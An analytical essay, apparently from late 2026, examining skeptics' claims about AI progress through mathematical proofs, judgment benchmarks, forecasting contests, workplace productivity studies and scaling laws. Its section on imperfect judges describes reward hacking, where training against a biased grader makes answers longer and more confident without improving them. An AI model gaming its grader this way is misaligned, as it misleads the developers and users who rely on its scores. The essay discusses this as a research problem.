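Gebru and Bender wrote two weeks before the October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is intractably hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for much of her career. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, but she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a strange recursive construction, where researchers had expected one of the codes they already knew. A code here is a way of spreading information out so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. Moshkovitz did not recognize the proof's central device despite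 her years on the problem, which is strong evidence that the idea was new.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, the proof must contain one or the other. But he may have been wrong, and existing tools may have been enough for anyone able to combine them at sufficient length. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable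 travesty of slop". Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains new ideas.

Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, comparing it with Claude's work may help by showing whether Claude found the same route.

Aaronson (2026) uses the old phrase "stochastic parrots" ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and many readers missed the irony. In *The Mathocalypse*, he says that all 372 papers he counted in the October release contain clever new ideas, though he grants that hardly anyone had yet understood them. Some of those papers may well turn out to be routine, but the Unique Games proof alone is enough to refute the view that AI can only rearrange known methods.

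Whether the models followed a drilled routine also depends on how they found their proofs. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not disclose its procedure, its training data or how often the model failed. He says the system could be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works only in mathematics. A model that proposes millions of arguments and lets a checker reject the bad ones would, in one sense, still be following a drilled routine of trying something, testing it and revising. Mathematicians follow a similar routine, but they can make far fewer attempts. Without the failure rate, we can't tell how much of the success came from insight and how much from search.

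### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) offer a narrower version of the claim that fits the mathematical results better. They argue that models reason deeply only in fields that already have rigorous abstractions, such as mathematics and programming. A proof uses exact definitions and rules of inference that people developed over centuries and wrote down in full. A model can reach conclusions nobody has reached before and still depend on that written framework. They say models generalize poorly in fields without one. They propose building explicit frameworks for medicine, law and other subjects, and training small specialized models on them.

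Much of working life has no such framework. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that we know more than we can tell, and the forum post gives examples relevant to AI. Because of privacy rules, there are almost no transcripts of psychotherapy, so even students find it hard to see how experienced therapists work. High-stakes negotiations happen behind closed doors. A factory may use a machine that nobody has ever made a video about. A model can't have learned these things from its training data, and its developers would have trouble building a practice environment for them. Whether drilling a model in checkable tasks also improves its performance at this kind of work is a separate dispute.

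People use the word "unwritten" for two different problems. Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down. In the database test by Asawa and colleagues, the agents had no document showing which prices were in cents and which were in dollars, and they found out by running queries. An agent that explores well can recover much of this kind of know-how, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models have become good at exploring. Other know-how is hard to put into words at all, and to learn it an agent needs examples, or practice with someone who can correct it.

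Patel's macrophage example involves both. The lab could explain in a paragraph how it prepares its slides, but a biologist may not be able to say what makes one dot look wrong. She could still show a model 50 labeled images in its context window, without a training pipeline. Patel's argument depends on this not working well enough, and *Humanity's First Exam* gives some reason to agree with him, though a different one from his. Models still misjudge partly hidden and overlapping objects in ordinary pictures, so they may fail at the microscope because of poor visual perception. A fair test would give the same 50 images to a model and a new lab assistant, then compare how well they do on the next day's slides.

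## The claim that AI progresses only where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's attempts, which software can do for code and formal proofs. But software can't tell whether a research question was worth asking or whether a company entered the right market. People judge these things slowly and often disagree. Skeptics conclude that AI will keep improving at code and mathematics but improve little at choosing goals, judging quality or setting a research direction.

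If they are right, the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence about human-level AI than they seem, because a computer can check a proof. The same goes for the growth in time horizons, which METR measured mostly on tasks that software can score. A manager or a lead scientist spends much of the day on work that can't be checked this way.

Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) reports similarly uneven progress across the categories of AstaBench, which tests AI agents on scientific work. Top scores had risen substantially since the previous year, with large gains in the category for writing and running code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 58.0% overall.

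Some of the unevenness may come from measurement, since people mostly test AI on tasks with a clear right answer. Where no test of judgment exists, people could miss either progress or a lack of it.

### What happens when the judge is imperfect

Developers can replace the checking program with a person, a model trained to predict people's ratings, or a language model that grades the work directly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that the scores these models give are only proxies for what the developers want.

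Suppose a model writes 100 research proposals and a judge picks the best. Take the typical spread in quality among the proposals as one unit, and call the typical size of the judge's error σ. If quality and error each follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other, the winner's true quality is, on average, this many units above the mean:

2.5 / √(1 + σ²)

| Judge's typical error (σ) | Score the judge gives the winner | Winner's true quality |
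|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

When a judge scores several attempts and the highest-scoring one is selected, a noisier judge tends to give the winner a higher score even though the winner is actually worse. Training that reinforces the highest-scoring attempts repeats this selection many times, so a noisy judge slows learning while making it look faster.

A consistent bias in the judge can do more harm than random errors, which still allow some progress. If a judge tends to prefer long, confident answers, training will make answers longer and more confident whether or not they improve, and the padding may eventually make them worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the damage but also limits how much the model can learn.

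Human judges are only a temporary solution. Yang and colleagues note that judges cost more as the work gets longer, and that once a task reaches the limit of an expert's ability, judges may need a model's help to find mistakes in the work.

### Ways around a missing checker

One remedy is to break a vague judgment into smaller ones. To judge whether a proposal is good, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the proposal makes a testable prediction and takes account of earlier work. A language model can apply the rubric to thousands of attempts and grade each one several times. In the example above, averaging nine independent gradings would cut the judge's error from 3 to 1 and raise the winner's true quality from 0.8 to 1.8.

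Nine copies of one model aren't independent, and averaging doesn't remove the biases they share. Yang and colleagues warn that when a model, its grader and the program that invents its tasks all learn together, they may adapt to one another while performance by any outside standard stagnates or declines.

Skills learned on checkable tasks may also transfer to tasks that require judgment. Someone debugging a program has to decide which explanation is most likely and which is easiest to test, and a scientist choosing an experiment makes similar decisions. The best evidence for transfer would be a model that got better at judgment after training only on checkable tasks. Outsiders can't look for this evidence while labs keep their training tasks private.

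A third reply is that long projects contain many checkable steps. A vague research question leads to code that has to run and predictions that turn out right or wrong. Eventually the outcome can be checked too, when a drug works or a company goes bankrupt. But one result after a year's work gives little guidance about which decisions mattered. And the checkable steps show whether somebody carried out the project well, not whether it was the right project.

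### Two tests of judgment at METR

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one task, which was close to METR's own daily work, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something important and be hard to pass by a trick, and no program can check for either. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful.

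In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are workable methods for grading philosophy numerically. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated how central each critique's target was to the position, how strongly the critique attacked it, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was and how much of it was beside the point. With expert opinion as the standard, one can then test whether a model ranks two critiques of the same position in the experts' order, or how close its ratings come to theirs.

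METR did find that models have improved at designing evaluations. It rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It still found none of the designs useful, presumably because the bar is a minimum standard for a serious proposal, and a design can meet it without anyone wanting to run it. If so, counting useful designs is a poor way to follow progress, since the count would stay at zero through most of the improvement.

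The zero should also be compared with people's results, since most human ideas for new evaluations presumably fail too. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written skeptically about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

OpenAI reported a related gap two days before METR's update, when it found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But METR's original tasks were easier to do as well as easier to check, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from checkability.

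### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes another test, in which the task is to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four judges per question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

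At first the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen label for these pairs 77% of the time.

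The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range expected from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The model that came first on *Humanity's First Exam* did no better than chance at recognizing the research that experts prefer.

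With 92 pairs, however, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would have averaged about 60%, which is what Fable 5 got. The true uncertainty is larger, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The test therefore can't rank the models, and the November rerun doesn't show that judgment got worse.

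Fable 5 seems to have done more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned longer, and by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it had to rate each proposal separately. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The overall score of 60% implies that it picked the experts' choice in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

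This looks like a bias rather than an inability to tell good proposals from bad ones. Judges were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Such a bias may be fairly easy to correct. The models also made cruder errors. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated preferences by up to 25 points. When given examples of the experts' choices, models often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked.

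### Are the experts right?

The human figure of 77% is also less reliable than it looks, because in many of the pairs no single outside researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead simulated a judge by drawing one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who provided the label. In the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply only to clear cases. If the test had included every pair, human agreement would have been only slightly better than chance.

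A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and complained that Fable 5 had reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. The reader thought neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough to go on for a considered opinion. The recorded discussions partly support this, since one of the two researchers had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements. In another 23%, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Experiments could settle disagreements of that kind, but nobody ran any.

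TASTE therefore measures whether a model shares the preferences of ten people from two neighboring institutions. A model that predicted the projects' results better than those people did could get a low score. The same is true of METR's tests to the extent that they use the raters' own opinion as the standard.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. As a group, the proposals cited as wide a range of work as the researchers' papers and covered the same tasks and methods, but they rarely included the specific approaches the researchers pursued.

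A proposal that matches no human paper might be original, so experts also reviewed AI proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which counts against the theory that the models had found opportunities people missed. The comparison somewhat favors people, since their ideas had survived long enough to become papers, while nobody had tried the AI's. But it rests on far more material than TASTE, and its results point in the same direction. The models can identify what a field is working on but are poor at picking an approach that will work.

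### Forecasts, where the answer comes later

Forecasting contests test judgment against events instead of opinions. A forecaster might have to estimate how likely a government is to fall by December, weighing patchy and conflicting evidence much as a strategist does. No program can check the estimate when it is made, but the outcome is known a few months later.

AI did very well at forecasting in 2026. In September, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* and the Hindustan Times's *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August, the professionals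 led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only where a program can score the work immediately. A skeptic can reply that forecasts can still be checked, just later. Labs can train a model on thousands of old questions by showing it the news from before each event and scoring its forecast against the outcome. The contest also provides the question and defines in advance what counts as the answer, so a forecaster doesn't need much of the judgment that a strategist would.

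The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. Many kinds of work that seem to be matters of judgment, including lending, hiring and much of medicine, have outcomes that arrive late. Research direction is different because the outcomes are few, and a lab learns only how its chosen project turned out, not what would have become of the one it rejected. Researchers have looked for substitutes, such as citation counts, but these are also imperfect measures.

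### How wide the gap is

The best AI systems now match professionals on questions that events eventually settle and that have many past cases to learn from, but AI is still behind on work that only experts can judge. The 17-point gap on TASTE is too uncertain to show how far behind it is, but the blinded reviews and METR's ratings make it unlikely that the gap is an accident of one small test.

The gap is probably closing, though the evidence is thin. METR's raters saw a clear improvement within a year, while TASTE shows no trend across model generations but is too small to detect a modest one. Neither result resembles the steady doubling of time horizons, so for now the evidence favors the skeptics' claim that judgment improves more slowly than coding.

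Poor judgment may also hold AI back less than the skeptical argument assumes, because people can supply the judgment it lacks. In its study of Anthropic in early November, METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. The estimate deserves caution because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. Still, if the estimate is roughly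 right, models with mediocre research taste have been very useful to researchers with better taste, though an AI that replaced those researchers would need that taste too.

A better test would be to carry out both the rejected and the preferred proposals and see which were worth doing. The human-written proposals on which TASTE's were modeled allow for four months of work and $15,000 a month in computing. At that rate, running all 50 proposals in the benchmark would cost up to $3 million, plus the researchers' time. As agents take over more of the experimental work, they could replace much of that time, which would make it cheaper to find out whether the experts or the models had chosen better.

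## The claim that test scores overstate useful work

In tests, AI agents can now finish programming tasks that take a skilled person about a week, yet people still do most of the world's office work. Skeptics argue that if AI were close to human level, its effect on work would be far larger, so the tests must leave out something that a job requires. This claim applies to programming as well as to work that requires judgment, so it would still matter even if software could check the answer to every task.

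Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople post METR's chart of time horizons to suggest, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Skeptics reject this common inference. METR had been more careful, and wrote in its 2025 paper that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear.

### Weak workers or slow employers?

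The rival explanation is that companies are slow to adopt tools that already work. Before an agent can do much for a company, someone has to give it access to files, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganize other people's jobs around it. That can take years, during which the tests could be accurate even though output hardly changes.

Patel's December 2025 essay dismisses this explanation as "cope". Patel argues that an AI that resembled a human employee would be easier to take on than a person. It could read the company's messages and documents within minutes, and a manager who liked one copy could hire a thousand more without the usual risk of a bad hire. Companies already go to the trouble of hiring people, so they would hardly hesitate to hire such an AI.

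That argument is convincing for an AI that can do a whole job, but less so for one that can do 60% of an accountant's tasks, because the firm still needs the accountant and has to work out how to divide the job. Slow adoption is therefore a plausible explanation for the small effect of today's AI, but it would be a poor one if AI were already at human level by the remote-worker definition.

To separate the two explanations, we can look at people who already use AI heavily. If slow adoption is the only explanation, agents should do about as well on these people's work as they do in tests. If agents do much worse, the tests overstate what AI can do. A randomized trial can also help because it randomly assigns who uses AI on which task, so people's reluctance to use AI doesn't affect the result.

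### What a test leaves out

SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent gets a report and the code as it was before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix makes the project's automatic tests succeed. Before the agent starts, people have already done much of the job by deciding that the bug was worth fixing, describing it clearly and setting up the software. The agent doesn't have to ask a colleague why a strange line of code is there, and the requirements don't change halfway through. The score also doesn't reflect whether the fix makes the code harder to maintain a year later.

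Some of this makes the test harder, since a worker can ask about unclear instructions. But automatic scoring mostly helps the AI. In a study published in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked people who maintain some of the projects in the benchmark to review repairs written by AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. A repair can pass and still break something else, ignore the project's conventions, or solve the problem in a way that nobody wants to maintain.

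Maintainers also reject some human code that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted for this. It did not let the agents respond to criticism, which any human contributor could do, and the newest agents dated from 2025. The figure of one half is therefore probably too harsh for current AI in normal use. Even so, an agent that passes 80% of the tests may produce a usable repair only about 40% of the time.

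### Programmers at work

METR's first trial of developer productivity, in early 2025, used real work rather than artificial tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, that they needed to do on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

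The best models of that time had a 50% horizon of about an hour, but they didn't necessarily save the developers time on a two-hour task. The developers knew their code so well that explaining a task to the AI and checking the result could take longer than writing the code themselves. METR used newcomers as the human standard in its tests, and they would have gained more from the help.

The slowdown no longer holds for current AI. METR repeated the experiment with later models, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these speed developers up materially, but that the method can no longer show by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest. If the developer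 withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no benefit.

Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who normally needs two hours per task might give three tasks to three agents and finish them all in three hours. Each task took 50% longer by the clock, but the developer did six hours' work in three.

The developers in the first trial misjudged both the size and the direction of the effect, even after months of using such tools. Surveys in which people estimate how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence unless other evidence supports them.

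### From code to products

A company that orders its staff to use AI removes much of the adoption problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (code changes proposed for review) per developer doubled, and the share that was later reversed did not rise.

The extra code is hard to dismiss as junk because the rate of reversals stayed steady. However, developers told to double their number of changes can split one change into two, and some of the code that was kept may not have been needed. The study shows that AI can help a whole workforce produce far more acceptable code, but it doesn't show how much the firm benefited.

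According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

It is tempting to conclude that most of the extra code was worthless, but there is a simpler explanation. Let s be the share of the work on a release that consists of coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) and changes nothing else, the whole release speeds up by a factor of

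1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. If coding used to make up a little over a third of the work, releases would rise by 30% even if all the new code were as good as the old. The 180% is the top of a range, so the true share could well be different. Whatever the share, speeding up one part of a job moves the delay to the other parts, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting colleagues to agree.

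The coding tests may measure coding ability correctly and still be a poor guide to what a software company can produce. The skeptics are right that an AI able to do the whole job would have sped up the other two-thirds of the work too. But we can't tell from the releases whether AI failed at that work or companies hadn't yet tried using it for that. Downloads are even weaker evidence about AI, because public demand for new software is limited, however good the software is.

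### Benchmarks against company records

In November 2026, Naam tried to compare tests and real work directly by measuring both with 80% time horizons. For the models in use at each company, the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times the one seen in OpenAI's own research and 41 times the one seen in Google's.

Naam also compared the companies' records with the best AI available on September 1, whose 80% horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. The ratios are then even larger, at 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives the companies' own horizons, about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same horizons to get the ratios of 33 and 41, the benchmarks implied that the models in use could handle tasks of six to seven hours.

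Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons rather than measuring the horizons directly. The ECI is Epoch AI's combination of scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The conversion is reasonable up to a point, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the index and the logarithm of METR's horizon both began rising faster when reasoning models appeared. But because the index tracks the logarithm of the horizon, a small error in the index multiplies the horizon. If the index is too high by an amount worth three doublings, the horizon comes out eight times too long.

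*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that benchmark scores may show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better. Task length can be measured in a real unit, hours of human work, but a ratio of 33 in task length doesn't mean that AI is 33 times less capable than its scores suggest.

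METR's own results allow a rough check. Its latest 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is 0.18 times as long, as it was for GPT-5, it would be about seven hours. That fits the smaller ratios well, and the figure of 26.7 hours looks nearly four times too long. With the lower ratio that METR first found for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be less than three hours, and the gap with OpenAI's records would be about 14-fold. The ratios of 133 and 177 are best ignored, and 33 is closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle.

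### How OpenAI measured its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company scores real work. An AI agent reviews sessions in which researchers used coding agents, judges whether each request succeeded, and sorts the requests by how long a person would probably have needed. OpenAI leaves out requests with uncertain outcomes. Naam's numbers come from the sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), which used an updated method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

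EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for two bands of task length, which is enough to redo the comparison. We can place each band at its midpoint on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), draw the kind of curve METR uses through the two points, and read off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
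|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figure for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But it depends on extending the curve far below the measured tasks, so the agreement is reassuring but not conclusive.

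The 50% horizon is more encouraging. It grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tests. In October it was roughly equal to the horizon METR had measured for o3 in April 2025. By this measure, agents' performance on real research tasks was about a year and a half behind their performance on tests.

OpenAI's horizon hardly improved at 80% reliability, which supports Naam's complaint that it grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend. METR had found similar growth at both reliability levels on its tests. If OpenAI's figures are typical, agents in real work are getting better at long tasks without getting much more dependable on short ones. A manager deciding which work to hand over without checking it would care more about dependability on short tasks.

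### Is the comparison fair?

One reason the gap looks larger than it is is that METR times its tasks with newcomers. When METR gave outside contractors some work on its own code in 2025, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task it records as one hour might be five or more on METR's scale. The September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so we don't know how much of the gap this explains.

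Some research requests are also impossible. A researcher may ask for a speedup that the hardware can't deliver, or for the cause of a fault that left no trace. Most of METR's tasks, by contrast, come with evidence that somebody can do them. If one in ten of OpenAI's requests were impossible, the 80% horizon for October would be about 26 minutes on the rest, rather than 16. Together with a fivefold difference in human times, that would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about four.

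The success rate also depends on whether tasks that involved human intervention count as successes. Nobody can step in during a test, but a test's instructions are complete. In real work, a researcher may interrupt an agent because her request was vague or she has changed her mind, just as she would interrupt a human assistant. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half.

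A ratio of task lengths can also make a modest difference in success rates look large. Nguyen and Fithian showed that on METR's tests, a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than one of a few minutes. If this holds for research work, a small drop in the success rate could shorten the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to five.

Other differences would widen the gap. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they probably keep the work that agents do worst, so the success rate on everything a researcher does would be lower still. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap a little. The choice of tasks also makes the trend harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the improvement since March could reflect better models or better choices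 about what to hand over. Researchers who came to trust the agents may also have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

An average over all tasks also hides large differences. Between August and mid-October, according to EconoTimes, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write the code that serves finished models to users. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on it, so the low success rate may be due more to the demands of working within that system, which tests leave out, than to the programming itself.

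Naam's essay addresses three objections: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that some tasks are impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. The last is hard to assess. The Rundown AI reports that by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. By this count the change was rapid, but the figures can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, and Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to publish figures that can be.

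The similar ratio at Google fits the company's own assessment. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with people still involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work.

There is still a gap after accounting for all this, though it is probably smaller than 33 times. Slow adoption also can't explain the gap, because the researchers in OpenAI's records had already given the work to an agent.

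### How much is slow adoption?

Comparing OpenAI with everyone else makes slow adoption easier to see. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Use is nearly universal inside the company but lower and more uneven outside it, even though the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Anyone can buy the same product, so differences in what the AI can do are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

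OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's own legal, finance and recruiting departments moved most of their AI use to Codex only around April 2026, a year after its release. They then switched very quickly, and the average lawyer or recruiter there now produces more than 85% of their AI output with it. A year's delay at the company that makes the tool suggests that an ordinary law firm could take much longer. But Codex began as a tool for programmers and improved a great deal during that year, so the lawyers may have waited because the earlier versions didn't work well enough for them.

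Heavy use doesn't prove that the work is useful. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August, and the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. But an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. Some of the agents' time went into failed attempts, and researchers told OpenAI that they were tired of "AI slop".

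In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. A team that would rather have six people with agents than ten without them must believe that agents make each person at least 67% more productive. The METR trial is a reason to distrust such beliefs. However, some of OpenAI's records, which don't rely on anyone's opinion, also suggest that agents are useful. Attendance fell during 2026 at office hours where teams helped researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, apparently because people were taking their questions to agents.

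Agents have thus taken over real work that colleagues used to do, at a company where nearly everyone uses them. In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do "well-defined" tasks "under human direction" that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by its own later count, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Much of the difference is that the intern has people to define its tasks and direct its work, which in most jobs takes up a good part of somebody's day.

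## The claim that scaling will stall before human level

An agent that fails at most day-long tasks now may succeed at them in a year or two if models keep improving. Many skeptics expect the improvement to stop first. Scaling means improving models with more computing power, more data or larger networks while keeping broadly the same methods. The prediction that it will stall before human level can mean any of three things:

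- Labs will run out of data, money or computing power.
- Each further increase will bring so little improvement that it isn't worth the cost.
- Language models can't reach human level at any size, so somebody has to invent a new paradigm, meaning a method as different from them as they were from what came before.

Evidence for one argument that scaling will stall often doesn't support the others. A chip shortage, for example, wouldn't show that language models are the wrong method.

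### How a scaling law works

Training begins with a stage known as pretraining, in which the model only learns to predict text. Developers follow its progress with a number called the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. These forecasts rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is

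loss = floor + A · C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training. The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A and α from the data. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 1 and α is 0.05.

| Computing power | Loss above the floor | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
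| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

The first tenfold increase in computing power adds 9 units, the next adds 90 and the one after that 900, but each reduces the loss by slightly less than the one before. Halving the loss above the floor would take about a million times the original computing power.

Optimists and skeptics both accept that returns diminish in this sense, but they disagree about how much a small drop in loss is worth. On a long task, a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so ability may keep improving even as the loss curve flattens.

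The formula also holds only for a fixed method. If a lab finds an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, it moves down a row in the table without buying more chips.

### Will data or computing power run out?

As Ng pointed out, labs have already used up most of the open web, and this did slow one kind of scaling. Reinforcement learning partly replaced it. Labs now need more good tasks and reliable ways to score them, which they can make at a cost.

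Money is a more obvious limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, which would multiply it almost a hundredfold in five years. No industry can keep that up for long. But spending is only one of the three sources of growth in effective compute, so we can work out what would happen if spending stopped growing.

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
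|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 6.3 |

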